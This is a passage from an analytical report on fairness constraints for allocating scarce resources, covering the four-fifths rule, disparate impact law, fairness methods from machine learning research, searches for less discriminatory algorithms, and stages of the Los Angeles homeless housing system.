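In the allocation problem, group A's allocation rate *r*_A is the sum of its members' chances *pᵢ* divided by the number of its applicants, and *r*_B is the same for group B. The **ratio constraint** is then a pair of conditions:

*r*_B ≥ 0.8 × *r*_A and *r*_A ≥ 0.8 × *r*_B.

Both are needed if the designer does not know in advance which group will do worse. Some software combines them into a single range, requiring *r*_B/*r*_A to lie between 0.8 and 1.25 (1/0.8).

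The **difference constraint** limits the gap in percentage points:

|*r*_A − *r*_B| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. **Share bounds** instead limit the proportion of the homes that go to each group. If *K*_g is the number of homes that group *g* receives out of a total of *K*, the condition is

*β*_g ≤ *K*_g/*K* ≤ *α*_g,

with a lower bound *β*_g and an upper bound *α*_g for each group. A designer might allow each group a share of the homes between 80% and 125% of its share of the applicants. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants, so it would have to receive between 32% and 50% of the homes.

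With exactly 100 homes to give out, the limits permit the following results.

| Limit | Homes that group B may receive | Lowest impact ratio permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 35 to 45 | 0.81 |
| Difference of at most 5 points | 28 to 52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of at most 10 points | 16 to 64 | 0.29 |
| Share of homes between 80% and 125% of share of applicants | 32 to 50 | 0.67 |

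The ranking gives group B 25 homes, so it satisfies only the ten-point limit. How large a ratio between groups a limit in percentage points allows depends on the share of applicants who can succeed. Ten points would be a moderate limit for a bank that approves half its applicants, since rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of 0.8. When only a tenth of applicants can succeed, the same limit would let the city house 14% of group A and 4% of group B, a ratio of about 0.29.

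The share bounds also use an 80% threshold, but they permit some policies that fail the four-fifths rule because they compare each group's rate with the citywide rate, while the four-fifths rule compares it with the rate of the most successful group. If group B receives 32 homes, its rate of 8% is 80% of the citywide rate of 10%. But group A's rate is then 11.3%, and the ratio of 8 to 11.3 is 0.71, which is below the required 0.8. Two teams could therefore both report that they had "applied the 80% rule" and permit different allocations.

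### How the rule entered computer science

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, gave the rule its best-known mathematical form. They describe disparate impact as arising when a selection process has "widely different outcomes for different groups, even as it appears to be neutral". This is a fair summary of the first step of a legal claim, although a plaintiff must also show causation. Their formal definition is narrower. A data set has disparate impact if

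P(yes | minority) / P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8,

where P(yes | minority) is the proportion of the minority group who receive the favourable decision.

Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the Guidelines line by line. Under the Guidelines, certain agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact in employment cases. The definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, for any yes-or-no decision and any protected attribute. It also puts the majority's rate in the denominator, where the Guidelines put the highest group's rate. If the hypothetical city gave 40 homes to group A and 60 to group B, the rates would be 6.7% and 15%. The Guidelines' ratio would be 0.44, which clearly fails, but with A as the majority the definition's ratio would be 2.25, which passes.

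Lawyers have disagreed about whether the law protects majorities in this way. Some American scholars have held that white people and men cannot bring disparate impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that view, citing the Duke Power opinion's ban on preference for any group. A designer who uses the one-sided formula takes a side in this dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

Feldman and colleagues also worked out when a set of features *could* produce a failing ratio, even if no decision had yet been made. Their reasoning starts from how much a decision reveals about group membership. Let the higher allocation rate be *a* and the lower one *b*, and suppose someone guesses that everyone who received a home is from the higher-rate group and everyone else is from the lower-rate group. The guess is wrong for a fraction *b* of the lower-rate group and a fraction 1 − *a* of the other. Averaged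 over the two groups, the error is (*b* + 1 − *a*)/2. If the ratio fails, *a* is at least 1.25*b*, so the error is at most

1/2 − *b*/8.

Guessing by coin toss has an error of 1/2. The converse also holds. If someone can predict group membership this accurately from the permitted features, a rule that allocates homes using that prediction would fail the test. An auditor can therefore train a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features and check its accuracy.

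The test gives a warning very easily when the resource is scarce. With *b* at 6.25%, as in the hypothetical city, the limit is an average error of 49.2%, so features that reveal almost nothing about group membership are enough to make a failing rule possible. Nearly any real application form would contain such features, so a positive result is weak evidence about the rule the city actually uses.

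### From hiring to clusters

Two years later, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to clustering, the task of sorting data into sets of similar items. They present *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* as an application of the disparate impact doctrine, under which "each protected class must have approximately equal representation in every cluster". Each item is red or blue, and a cluster's balance is the smaller of its red-to-blue and blue-to-red ratios. The balance of the clustering is that of its least balanced cluster.

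In the hypothetical city, the housed and the refused can be treated as two clusters. Under the ranking, 75 people from A and 25 from B are housed, a balance of 0.33. The refused are 525 people from A and 375 from B, a balance of 0.71. The clustering's score is the lower of the two balances, 0.33. The best possible score is 0.67, which the city reaches by giving 60 homes to A and 40 to B. Giving 50 homes to each group would balance the housed perfectly, but the score would be 0.64 because the refused would be 550 people from A and 350 from B.

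Disparate impact doctrine does not require equal representation in every cluster. The Supreme Court rejected something close to that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case that the Office of Legal Counsel discusses at length. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the canning line were not white, while most workers in other jobs were. An appeals court had accepted this contrast as enough for the first step of a claim. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to identify the particular hiring practices that had caused it. The Court reasoned that if the contrast alone were enough, many employers would have no practical defence except racial quotas. Congress overturned another part of the ruling in 1991 but kept the requirement to identify particular practices.

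If we treat the cannery's workforce as a clustering, it had two badly unbalanced clusters. Both would fail the fairlet formula, regardless of who had applied for which jobs or how the employer had chosen among them. (Deciding whom to count as a possible applicant is also difficult.) The formula can still be useful for clustering, where often nobody has applied for anything and there is no separate hiring practice to identify. But the word "doctrine" makes the formula seem more authoritative than it is.

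Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, generalise the approach by letting the user set a minimum and a maximum share of each cluster for every group. A person may belong to several groups at once. In their experiments, a group's share of a cluster can range from 80% to 125% of its share of the data, a tolerance they connect to the four-fifths rule. These bounds would let the hypothetical city house group A at 11.3% and group B at 8%.

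They too describe the doctrine as requiring approximately equal representation, but they are more careful in adding that a breach is unlawful only when the decision-maker cannot justify it. They then treat justification as a question of how much quality a clustering must lose to become fair. That loss is worth knowing, but a court would want to know what the decision-maker needed the old policy for.

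### Counting refusals instead of homes

The ratio also depends on whether one counts homes or refusals. The hypothetical city refuses 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the same decisions fail the rule when one counts homes.

With so few homes, a ratio of refusal rates can hardly fail the test. If the city gave all 100 homes to group A and none to group B, it would refuse 83.3% of A and 100% of B, and the ratio of 0.83 would still pass. When nearly everyone succeeds, the same is true of a ratio of success rates. A benefits office that renews payments for 99% of one group and 98% of another has a ratio of 0.99 for renewals but 0.5 for refusals, because people in the second group are twice as likely to lose their payments.

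The difference constraint avoids this problem, since the gap is 6.25 points whether the city counts homes received or refusals. A ratio of odds also avoids it. In group A one person receives a home for every seven refused, and in group B one for every fifteen. Dividing 1/15 by 1/7 gives 0.47, and using the odds of refusal instead gives the reciprocal. Neither measure is as simple as the four-fifths rule, which appealed to officials who had many complaints to review and no statistician.

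For employment, the Guidelines compare selection rates, on the reasonable assumption that applicants want to be selected. Watkins and Chen point out that a general formula requires someone to decide which outcome is favourable, and that this can be less obvious outside hiring. For example, being granted bail does little good for a defendant who cannot afford it. In the Dallas housing case, the complaint was that a state agency had approved too many subsidised homes in black neighbourhoods.

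### A screening rule or a definition

Watkins and Chen think computer scientists should stop calling the ratio "disparate impact". In their view, the field named one step of one agency's procedure after a whole body of law. They call this epistemic trespassing, which occurs when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. A low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a violation. The four-fifths rule also has little authority outside employment. The Justice Department's manual on Title VI warns that "not every type of disparity" suits the rule, and the main fair-lending regulations do not mention it.

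The mistake has spread to software for measuring fairness. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven packages and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. By February 2022, users had downloaded the open-source ones more than 600,000 times. The documentation for one package, Audit-AI, described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to measures that the Guidelines never addressed, such as each group's false positive rate. A commercial tool for mortgage lenders used cut-offs of 80% and 90%.

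The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which called its measure a "selection rate ratio" and suggested no threshold. This did not always stop users from applying one. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who, unable to find a threshold in Fairlearn, took 0.8 from IBM's rival package. People who measure a disparity want to know how much is too much, and if a careful tool gives no threshold, they will take one from a less careful tool.

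This demand for a number is also the best reply to Watkins and Chen, whose own history shows why a crude threshold can be useful. The agencies had far more complaints than they could investigate, and a two-minute calculation helped them choose among them. A city that runs dozens of allocation programmes has a similar problem. It could calculate each programme's impact ratio every month and send those with the lowest ratios to someone with the time and training to investigate. For this purpose, it does not matter that 0.8 was a compromise between 0.7 and 0.9, as long as the threshold catches most of the serious cases without overwhelming reviewers with trivial ones.

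The 0.8 threshold probably does not do that for scarce goods. The hypothetical city's ratio is 0.5 with 100 homes and would be 0.98 with 165, although the ranking is the same. A city that uses one threshold for every programme will tend to flag its scarcest resources, including some that it allocates sensibly. It would do better to set the threshold after looking at its own programmes, and to report the number of applicants and the standard error beside each ratio.

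This defence applies to a threshold that starts an inquiry, but less easily to one inside the optimisation. Watkins and Chen invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the hypothetical city requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and otherwise maximises total benefit, the algorithm will give group B 35 homes and stop, because moving another home would lower the total and isn't needed to meet the limit. An auditor could then learn from a ratio of 0.81 only that the city had switched the constraint on.

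The constraint also removes the employer's chance to justify a low ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel accuses the Guidelines of functioning as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate", but when the groups are racial, that phrase describes the formula better than the Guidelines.

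## Justified differences: need, necessity and less harmful alternatives

A designer can restore part of the defendant's chance to justify a disparity by changing whom the constraint compares. *Conditional parity* requires equal allocation rates only among people who are alike on an accepted factor, such as medical need, ability to repay or expected gain from a home. If *s* stands for that factor, the condition is

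*r*_A(*s*) = *r*_B(*s*) for every value of *s*,

where *r*_A(*s*) is the share of group A's applicants with the value *s* who receive the resource.

In the hypothetical city, the accepted factor could be the gain from a home. The ranking houses everyone who gains 0.50 and nobody else, so the housing rate in both groups is 100% in the top class and 0% in the lower classes. The allocation therefore satisfies conditional parity exactly, although it failed the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.5.

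Both results can hold because a group's overall rate is an average over its classes:

*r*_A = sum over *s* of P(*s* | A) × *r*_A(*s*).

If the rates within each class are equal, the overall rates can differ only because the mix of applicants differs. That difference in mix explains the whole gap in the hypothetical city.

A city can still fail the test. Suppose it finds 30 more homes and gives them to all 25 members of group A who gain 0.40 but only 5 of the 40 members of group B who gain the same. The rates in that class are then 100% for group A and 12.5% for group B. The total benefit is the same as under a fair lottery, so a city that monitored only the total would not notice the favouritism.

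Duke Power's diploma rule would satisfy the condition if *s*, the set of accepted factors, included a diploma, because the company applied the rule to both races alike. Any group-blind policy passes if *s* includes every factor the policy uses. If *s* is empty, the condition becomes parity in allocation. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a diploma was related to the job, and whoever chooses *s* makes the same kind of judgment before the calculation starts.

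### Equal chances among candidates

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, apply the idea to a single class of people. They divide each group into candidates, whom the allocator would like to reach, and everyone else. For a bank, the candidates are the people who would repay a loan. An allocation is fair if a candidate's chance of receiving the resource is about the same in every group:

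|*f*_A − *f*_B| ≤ *α*,

where *f*_A is the expected share of group A's candidates who receive it and *α* is the largest gap allowed. This adapts equality of opportunity, which Moritz Hardt and others had proposed for yes-or-no predictions. It places no condition on how the allocator treats people who are not candidates.

The result depends on how well the allocator can identify the applicants it wants to reach. Suppose the hypothetical city wants to reach the 100 applicants who gain 0.50. If its caseworkers can identify them, 75 homes for group A and 25 for group B will reach them all. If they cannot, and the city has to draw lots within each group, the same split gives each of them a 12.5% chance in A and a 6.25% chance in B. Equal chances would require 60 homes for A and 40 for B, which is parity in allocation. A city with poor estimates of need therefore has little basis for using need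 to justify a gap between the groups.

Allocators also have to learn how many candidates each group contains, and they usually see only the ones they serve. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Elzayn and colleagues model an allocator that can identify candidates and makes a new allocation each day. If it sends 20 units to a group with 12 candidates, it learns that there were 12, but if there were 60, it learns only that there were at least 20.

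They proved that when the permitted gap is very small, no method can guarantee a fair result in general unless it repeatedly sends each group enough units for half its members. Otherwise, the method could fail to distinguish between two patterns of need that differ only on rare days with very many candidates. In the hypothetical city, enough units for half of group A would be 300 homes, three times the whole supply.

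The problem becomes manageable if the daily numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of counts that depends only on their average. The algorithm estimates each group's average, computes the best fair allocation for those estimates, carries it out and updates the estimates. If the new plan would give some group nothing, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation, because a group that receives nothing produces no data and a mistaken estimate for it might never be corrected.

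Elzayn and colleagues tested this on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts between 2006 and 2016, about 564 a day. They allocated police officers among the districts and counted an allocation as fair if offenders faced a similar chance of arrest in every district. In the simulation, each officer caught one offender as long as the district had any left. With 50 officers, the fairness requirement did not reduce arrests if the chance of arrest could differ by ten percentage points between districts. With 400 officers, four points was enough. In a run with 500 officers, the learning algorithm reached a stable allocation well before the end of its 2,000 simulated days. It underestimated crime in every district, but consistently enough that the split between districts was still about right.

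These results treat reported crime as the true amount of crime, although some offences go unreported. The simulation also omits mistaken stops of innocent people, which real officers do make. The constraint would allow one district to bear most of those stops as long as offenders everywhere faced the same risk of being caught. This omission is more serious for policing than for housing, because a mistaken housing allocation still gives someone a home.

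### When the accepted factor measures the wrong thing

Any factor that justifies a gap has to be measured, and the measurement can favour one group. In a well-known example, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra care, such as closer attention from nurses. The algorithm did not use race and ranked patients by the predicted cost of their treatment. Its designers used cost as a measure of medical need because sicker people generally cost more to treat.

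*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, largely because they had received less care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in health at each score would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

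This policy satisfied conditional parity if the accepted factor was predicted cost, and violated it if the factor was health. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, asking it either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

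An audit can miss this kind of error if it uses the same measurement as the policy. Suppose 15 members of group B in the hypothetical city would gain 0.50 from a home, but the city has recorded them as gaining 0.40 because they slept in relatives' homes instead of shelters. The city still houses everyone recorded in the top class, so its audit shows a rate of 100% for both groups. In reality it has housed all 75 of group A's neediest applicants but only 25 of group B's 40, or 62.5%.

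Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, suggest choosing the constraint according to the quality of the record. If the record reliably shows which past decisions were right, a difference in results may have a legitimate explanation. They prefer to equalise the groups' overall rates when the record contains only past decisions that may have been biased. This advice is sensible, but it does not address the hospital's mistake, which was to use an accurate record of what patients had cost as a measure of need.

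Even a correctly measured factor can reflect an injustice. Members of group B might gain less from a home because the city builds its homes far from where they work. Conditional parity would permit the resulting gap, even though the city helped cause it.

In an American court, the defendant proposes a justification and the judge decides whether it is good enough. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) compares the standards for employment, housing and credit, and finds that all three refer to need or necessity. It argues that a company should have to defend its definition of good performance at this step, because otherwise the company could define performance so narrowly that no alternative would qualify. A programmer who chooses *s* makes the same kind of decision, usually with no opposing party to challenge it.

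### Holding performance fixed

Zafar and colleagues turned the third step of a claim, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, into an optimisation problem. They worked with models that give each person a score and approve everyone above a cut-off. Because the ratio between approval rates is hard to optimise directly, they used the covariance between group membership and the score:

*C* = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of (*zᵢ* − average *z*) × *dᵢ*.

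Here *N* is the number of people, *zᵢ* is 1 if person *i* belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, and *dᵢ* is that person's distance above or below the cut-off. If *C* is zero, the two groups have the same average score. Zafar and colleagues found in experiments that this usually brings the approval rates closer together, but they did not derive an exact relationship.

Their first formulation limits the disparity and then makes the prediction error as small as possible:

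minimise *L* subject to |*C*| ≤ *c*.

The second limits the error and minimises the disparity:

minimise |*C*| subject to *L* ≤ (1 + *γ*)*L\**.

*L* measures the model's error, *L\** is the smallest error it could achieve without a fairness constraint, and *γ* is the extra error that the designer will accept. Zafar and colleagues present the second version as a way to satisfy the business necessity clause. They say the law requires the least possible disparity for a given level of performance. This overstates the duty, since an American plaintiff normally has to produce a specific alternative, and that alternative only has to be *less* discriminatory.

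The hypothetical city can apply the second version to its total gain of 50. Moving a home from a member of group A who gains 0.50 to a member of group B who gains 0.40 lowers the total by 0.10. The smallest gap the city can reach between the groups therefore depends on how much total gain it is willing to lose, setting aside whether it may lawfully select people by group.

| Loss of benefit accepted | Lowest total gain allowed | Homes for group B | Impact ratio |
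|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 2% | 49.0 | 35 | 0.81 |
| 3% | 48.5 | 40 | 1.00 |

The first version would lead to the same allocations if the city set the corresponding limits on the gap, so the choice of version affects which number the city has to defend. Under the first, it must explain why a ratio of 0.64 is acceptable, and under the second, why it cannot bear a loss of more than 1%. An official can discuss the second question in terms of the programme's purpose, which makes it closer to the question a judge would ask.

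Zafar and colleagues tested both versions on real records, including those of 41,188 bank customers. On the bank records, the first version equalised approvals between age groups only by rejecting people whom the original model had approved, because that reduced accuracy the least. A bank looking for customers might not want this, so they added a guarantee that nobody in the favoured group would lose an approval. The model then had to approve more people from both groups, and it was less accurate for the same ratio of approval rates between them. A city with 100 homes to allocate cannot offer this guarantee, because every extra home for one group has to come from the other.

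Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost*, made the same reversal for clustering. If the groups lie far apart in the data, limits on each group's share of a cluster can force an algorithm to combine very dissimilar people, with no upper limit on the loss of quality. Citing business necessity, Esmaeili and colleagues instead cap the clustering cost at *U* and minimise the breach of the representation limits.

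When there are several groups, the designer has to decide whose breach to minimise. If Δ_*h* is group *h*'s worst breach in any cluster, the designer can minimise the sum of the Δ_*h*, minimise the largest of them, or minimise the largest, then the second largest, and so on. Suppose one policy gives three groups breaches of 0, 0 and 0.12, and another gives each of them 0.05. A designer minimising the sum would choose the first policy, with a total of 0.12 rather than 0.15, while one minimising the largest breach would choose the second.

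On American census data, the breaches fell close to zero as Esmaeili and colleagues raised the permitted cost. Finding the best solution is computationally hard, however, so they use an approximation. When it also has to choose the cluster centres, its guarantee allows a cost of (2 + *a*)*U*, where *U* is the ceiling and *a* is at least 1. The result could therefore cost three times the ceiling or more, which is a problem if the ceiling is meant to represent what the organisation needs. If the centres are already fixed, they can keep the cost within *U*.

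### How much disparity a search can remove

Black and colleagues argue that companies can often reduce a disparity without losing any accuracy. Two models can each be right about eight applicants out of ten but wrong about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If one model's errors fall mostly on women and the other's are spread evenly, a lender can choose the second, which is equally accurate. Model multiplicity arises because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as which features to include and how to fill in missing data, and several combinations may perform equally well.

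From this, Black and colleagues conclude that a company should have to search for less discriminatory models before deploying one. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity. Some courts reasoned this way soon after the Duke Power decision and required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975, the Supreme Court made the question a separate third step of the analysis. In 1991, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Alaskan cannery ruling, although the courts had not settled what that law was.

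The online lender Upstart tested this argument in practice when it agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried different sets of features and training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities whose performance fell within the original model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. The process took most of two years, and the parties could not agree on what counted as equal performance.

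*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents an audit that can also show when no less discriminatory alternative exists. The audit minimises disparity while limiting two errors that affect a lender's profit: refusing people who would repay and approving people who would not. It measures disparity as the gap between groups in the first error. It searches all linear models, which score applicants by adding up weighted features, so if it finishes without finding an improvement, no linear model would have done better on that data.

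They ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of starting model and three lending conditions, and found a linear model with a smaller gap every time. One of the largest reductions came in an audit of credit applicants, where the original model wrongly refused people with short credit histories at a rate 13.9 percentage points different from everyone else's. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points, and both of its error rates were slightly lower. In an income dataset, the starting gap was only 0.9 points, so there was little to remove.

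The improvement also appeared on fresh data in 15 of the 18 audits. Such checks are essential because a search can easily find a model that happens to suit the people in the audit. Gillis and colleagues used 200 of the 1,000 applicants in one German dataset for their search, with 56 features available. One original model refused 36.2% of the people who would repay, while its alternative refused none. A result that good on so few people is probably due in part to overfitting, meaning the model has adapted to their peculiarities.

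*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that any test that relies only on measured results would accept some alternatives that no bank could use. For example, a plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, and everyone who applied after the lender introduced its model. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data. The paper therefore proposes that an alternative should count only if one can *reasonably project* that it will be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants.

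They also worked out when accuracy and equal rates must conflict. Suppose 500 people in each of two groups apply for loans, and 300 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, or 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. If a model's score is the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, the perfect model scores 1. A rule with equal approval rates can score at most 0.8, for example by refusing 100 of the first group's repayers. A model that approves 85% of repayers and 10% of defaulters scores 0.75, so some rule with equal approval rates would do at least as well.

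This undermines the claim that greater equality always costs accuracy, but it does not tell the lender how to find the better rule. As Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation assumes that someone knows in advance who will repay. Their own experiments produced more modest results. They retrained ordinary models up to 100 times with small random changes and chose the version with the smallest gap in approval rates on a separate set of people. On census income data, this reduced the gap by about 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, and one type of model, the random forest, also became slightly more accurate. On the German credit data, they found no significant reduction.

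### When a search may stop

Critics of a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms say the search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the *least* discriminatory algorithm is computationally hard in general, even with full information about the population. With the same information, however, one can efficiently get as close to it as one likes. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a company does not need the least discriminatory model, and a plaintiff who finds a much better one than the company's has evidence that the company searched badly.

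Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. A company repeatedly trains models that meet its business needs and keeps the one with the smallest gap so far, *u*. The expected benefit of training one more is

(chance that the next model is better) × (average improvement if it is).

The second term cannot exceed *u*, because the gap cannot fall below zero. For the first term, they proved a limit that holds whatever the distribution of models looks like. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, the chance is at most

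1 − ((*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

except with probability *δ*. With *δ* at 5%, the limit is about 7.4% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best gap so far is 5 points, another model would on average reduce it by at most 0.37 points after 100 models and 0.05 points after 1,000. The company stops when the limit on the benefit falls below a threshold based on the cost of training.

This limit is cautious. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and sometimes fewer than ten models were enough. A company could show a court its certificate as evidence that it had searched in good faith.

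The certificate covers only one way of producing models, so it does not show what would happen if the company collected different data or used another type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search across model types "horizontal" and a search within one type "vertical", and recommends doing both. Changing what the model predicts may matter even more. In the hospital study, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group, and retraining a model to predict cost would not have revealed that option. A search can therefore be complete for a given method, dataset and target, but hardly beyond them.

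A company also has to decide how much worse an alternative may perform and still count as a less harmful alternative. In its 2020 guidance, HUD said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in its 2023 guidance it allowed some increase in cost. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports three rules of thumb among lenders. Some accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, some accept one within the current model's margin of error, and others accept one that beats an earlier version of their system.

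For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending. Upturn, a research and advocacy group that co-wrote the study, reports that methods of testing and searching vary widely between institutions. Some companies train thousands of models and pick the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance, but one participant complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance". The choice within that range can decide whether a policy meets the four-fifths rule. In the hypothetical city, a 1% tolerance would leave the impact ratio at 0.64, and a 2% tolerance would raise it to 0.81, just above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

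### The European test

European Union law treats justification as a question of proportionality. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers housing and other services as well as employment, a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove the justification, including that milder means would not have worked. European defendants already face something like the duty that Black and colleagues propose.

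The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the test in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. The company said this prevented tampering. The Court accepted that as a legitimate aim and told the Bulgarian court to check whether less harmful measures would achieve it. Even if none would, the Bulgarian court had to decide whether the harm to the residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

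That last question has no counterpart in the second formulation of Zafar and colleagues. If the hypothetical city accepts no loss of benefit, that formulation leaves no alternative to its ranking. A European judge could still ask whether an expected gain of 50 instead of 48.5 justifies giving group B half of group A's chance of a home. The city would then have to defend its ranking in court, and it has a good argument, since each home it reallocated would go to someone who needed it less.

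A designer could approximate proportionality by maximising

total benefit − *w* × disparity,

where the weight *w* states how much benefit the city would give up to reduce the gap by one point. The acceptable loss then grows with the size of the gap the city can remove. Black and colleagues propose something similar when they say that companies should spend more on a search if the disparity is severe. But the weight covers only harms that appear in the allocation rates. In the Bulgarian case, the residents also objected that the high meters branded the whole district as thieves, and that harm would have been the same whatever share of the electricity they received.

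## The stage at which equality is measured

An allocation rate doesn't measure how the allocator decided who was eligible or how people fared afterwards. Two groups can be equal at one of these stages and very unequal at the next, so a designer who wants equality has to decide at which stage to measure it.

### Four stages in Los Angeles

*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang et al., 2022) divides the Los Angeles housing system into four stages. In the first, a homeless person answers a survey, the VI-SPDAT, and receives a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Since 2012, HUD has required communities that take its money to use a standard assessment, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). In the second stage, a case manager uses the score to recommend a type of housing. People with severe needs are meant to go to permanent supportive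 housing, which has no time limit and comes with services, and people with moderate needs to rapid re-housing, which is temporary help with rent. In the third stage, the person either receives the housing or doesn't, depending partly on vacancies and on whether a landlord agrees. The fourth stage is the outcome, such as whether the person becomes homeless again within 24 months.

Black people in Los Angeles did worse than white people at the first stage, about as well at the third and worse again at the fourth. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, analysed more than 130,000 surveys for *Black and Latino homeless people rank lower on L.A.'s housing priority list* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). In 2021, 39% of white adults aged 25 and over scored in the highest-need group, compared with 33% of Black adults. Among people under 25, the figures were 67% and 46%. One researcher suggested that Black people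 may be more reluctant to tell a stranger about their dealings with doctors and police, which lowers their scores.

Yet Black people received at least a proportionate share of housing. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which runs the system, reported that they made up 40% of the homeless population in 2017 and 44% of the people in its permanent housing programmes. The disparity reappeared after people moved out. According to LAHSA's *Report and Recommendations of the Ad Hoc Committee on Black People Experiencing Homelessness* (2018), 14.2% of Black single adults who left supportive housing were homeless again within a year, compared with 7.3% of white single adults. For families with children, the rates were 13.5% and 3.7%. Rapid re-housing showed no such gap, with 3.4% of Black and 3.7% of white single adults returning to homelessness.

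An auditor who looked only at who received housing would have missed this and might have worried about a different group. Latino people were 35% of the homeless population but 30% of those housed, which puts their allocation rate at about 78% of the Black rate, just under the four-fifths threshold. (This is a rough figure, since it compares rounded shares with a one-night count instead of a list of applicants.)

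Los Angeles has since changed parts of the system. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAHSA now uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of ranking people by it, and that in July 2024 it took over from regional staff the job of matching people to supportive housing. A 19-item survey has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to a 2026 notice for a *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. The system's future is uncertain because HUD announced in June 2026 that it would suspend all funding to LAHSA and the local programmes it coordinates.

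### Parity at each stage

Let *g* be a person's group, *T* the type of housing a case manager recommends, *H* the type the person receives (which may be none), and *Y* the result, with *Y* = 1 for a good one. Jo and colleagues define four kinds of equality:

- Parity in recommendations means that P(*T* = *t* | *g*) is the same for every group, for each type of housing *t*.
- Equal faithfulness means that P(*H* = *h* | *T* = *t*, *g*) is the same for every group whenever *h* differs from *t*. Among people with the same recommendation, each group is equally likely to end up with something else.
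- Parity in allocation means that P(*H* = *h* | *g*) is the same for every group.
- Parity in outcomes means that P(*Y* = 1 | *g*) is the same for every group.

They do not define equality for the assessment stage. The Markup's comparison implies that the same share of each group should fall in the highest-need band, but this is a sensible goal only if the groups are equally vulnerable. If they are not, an accurate survey would fail the test.

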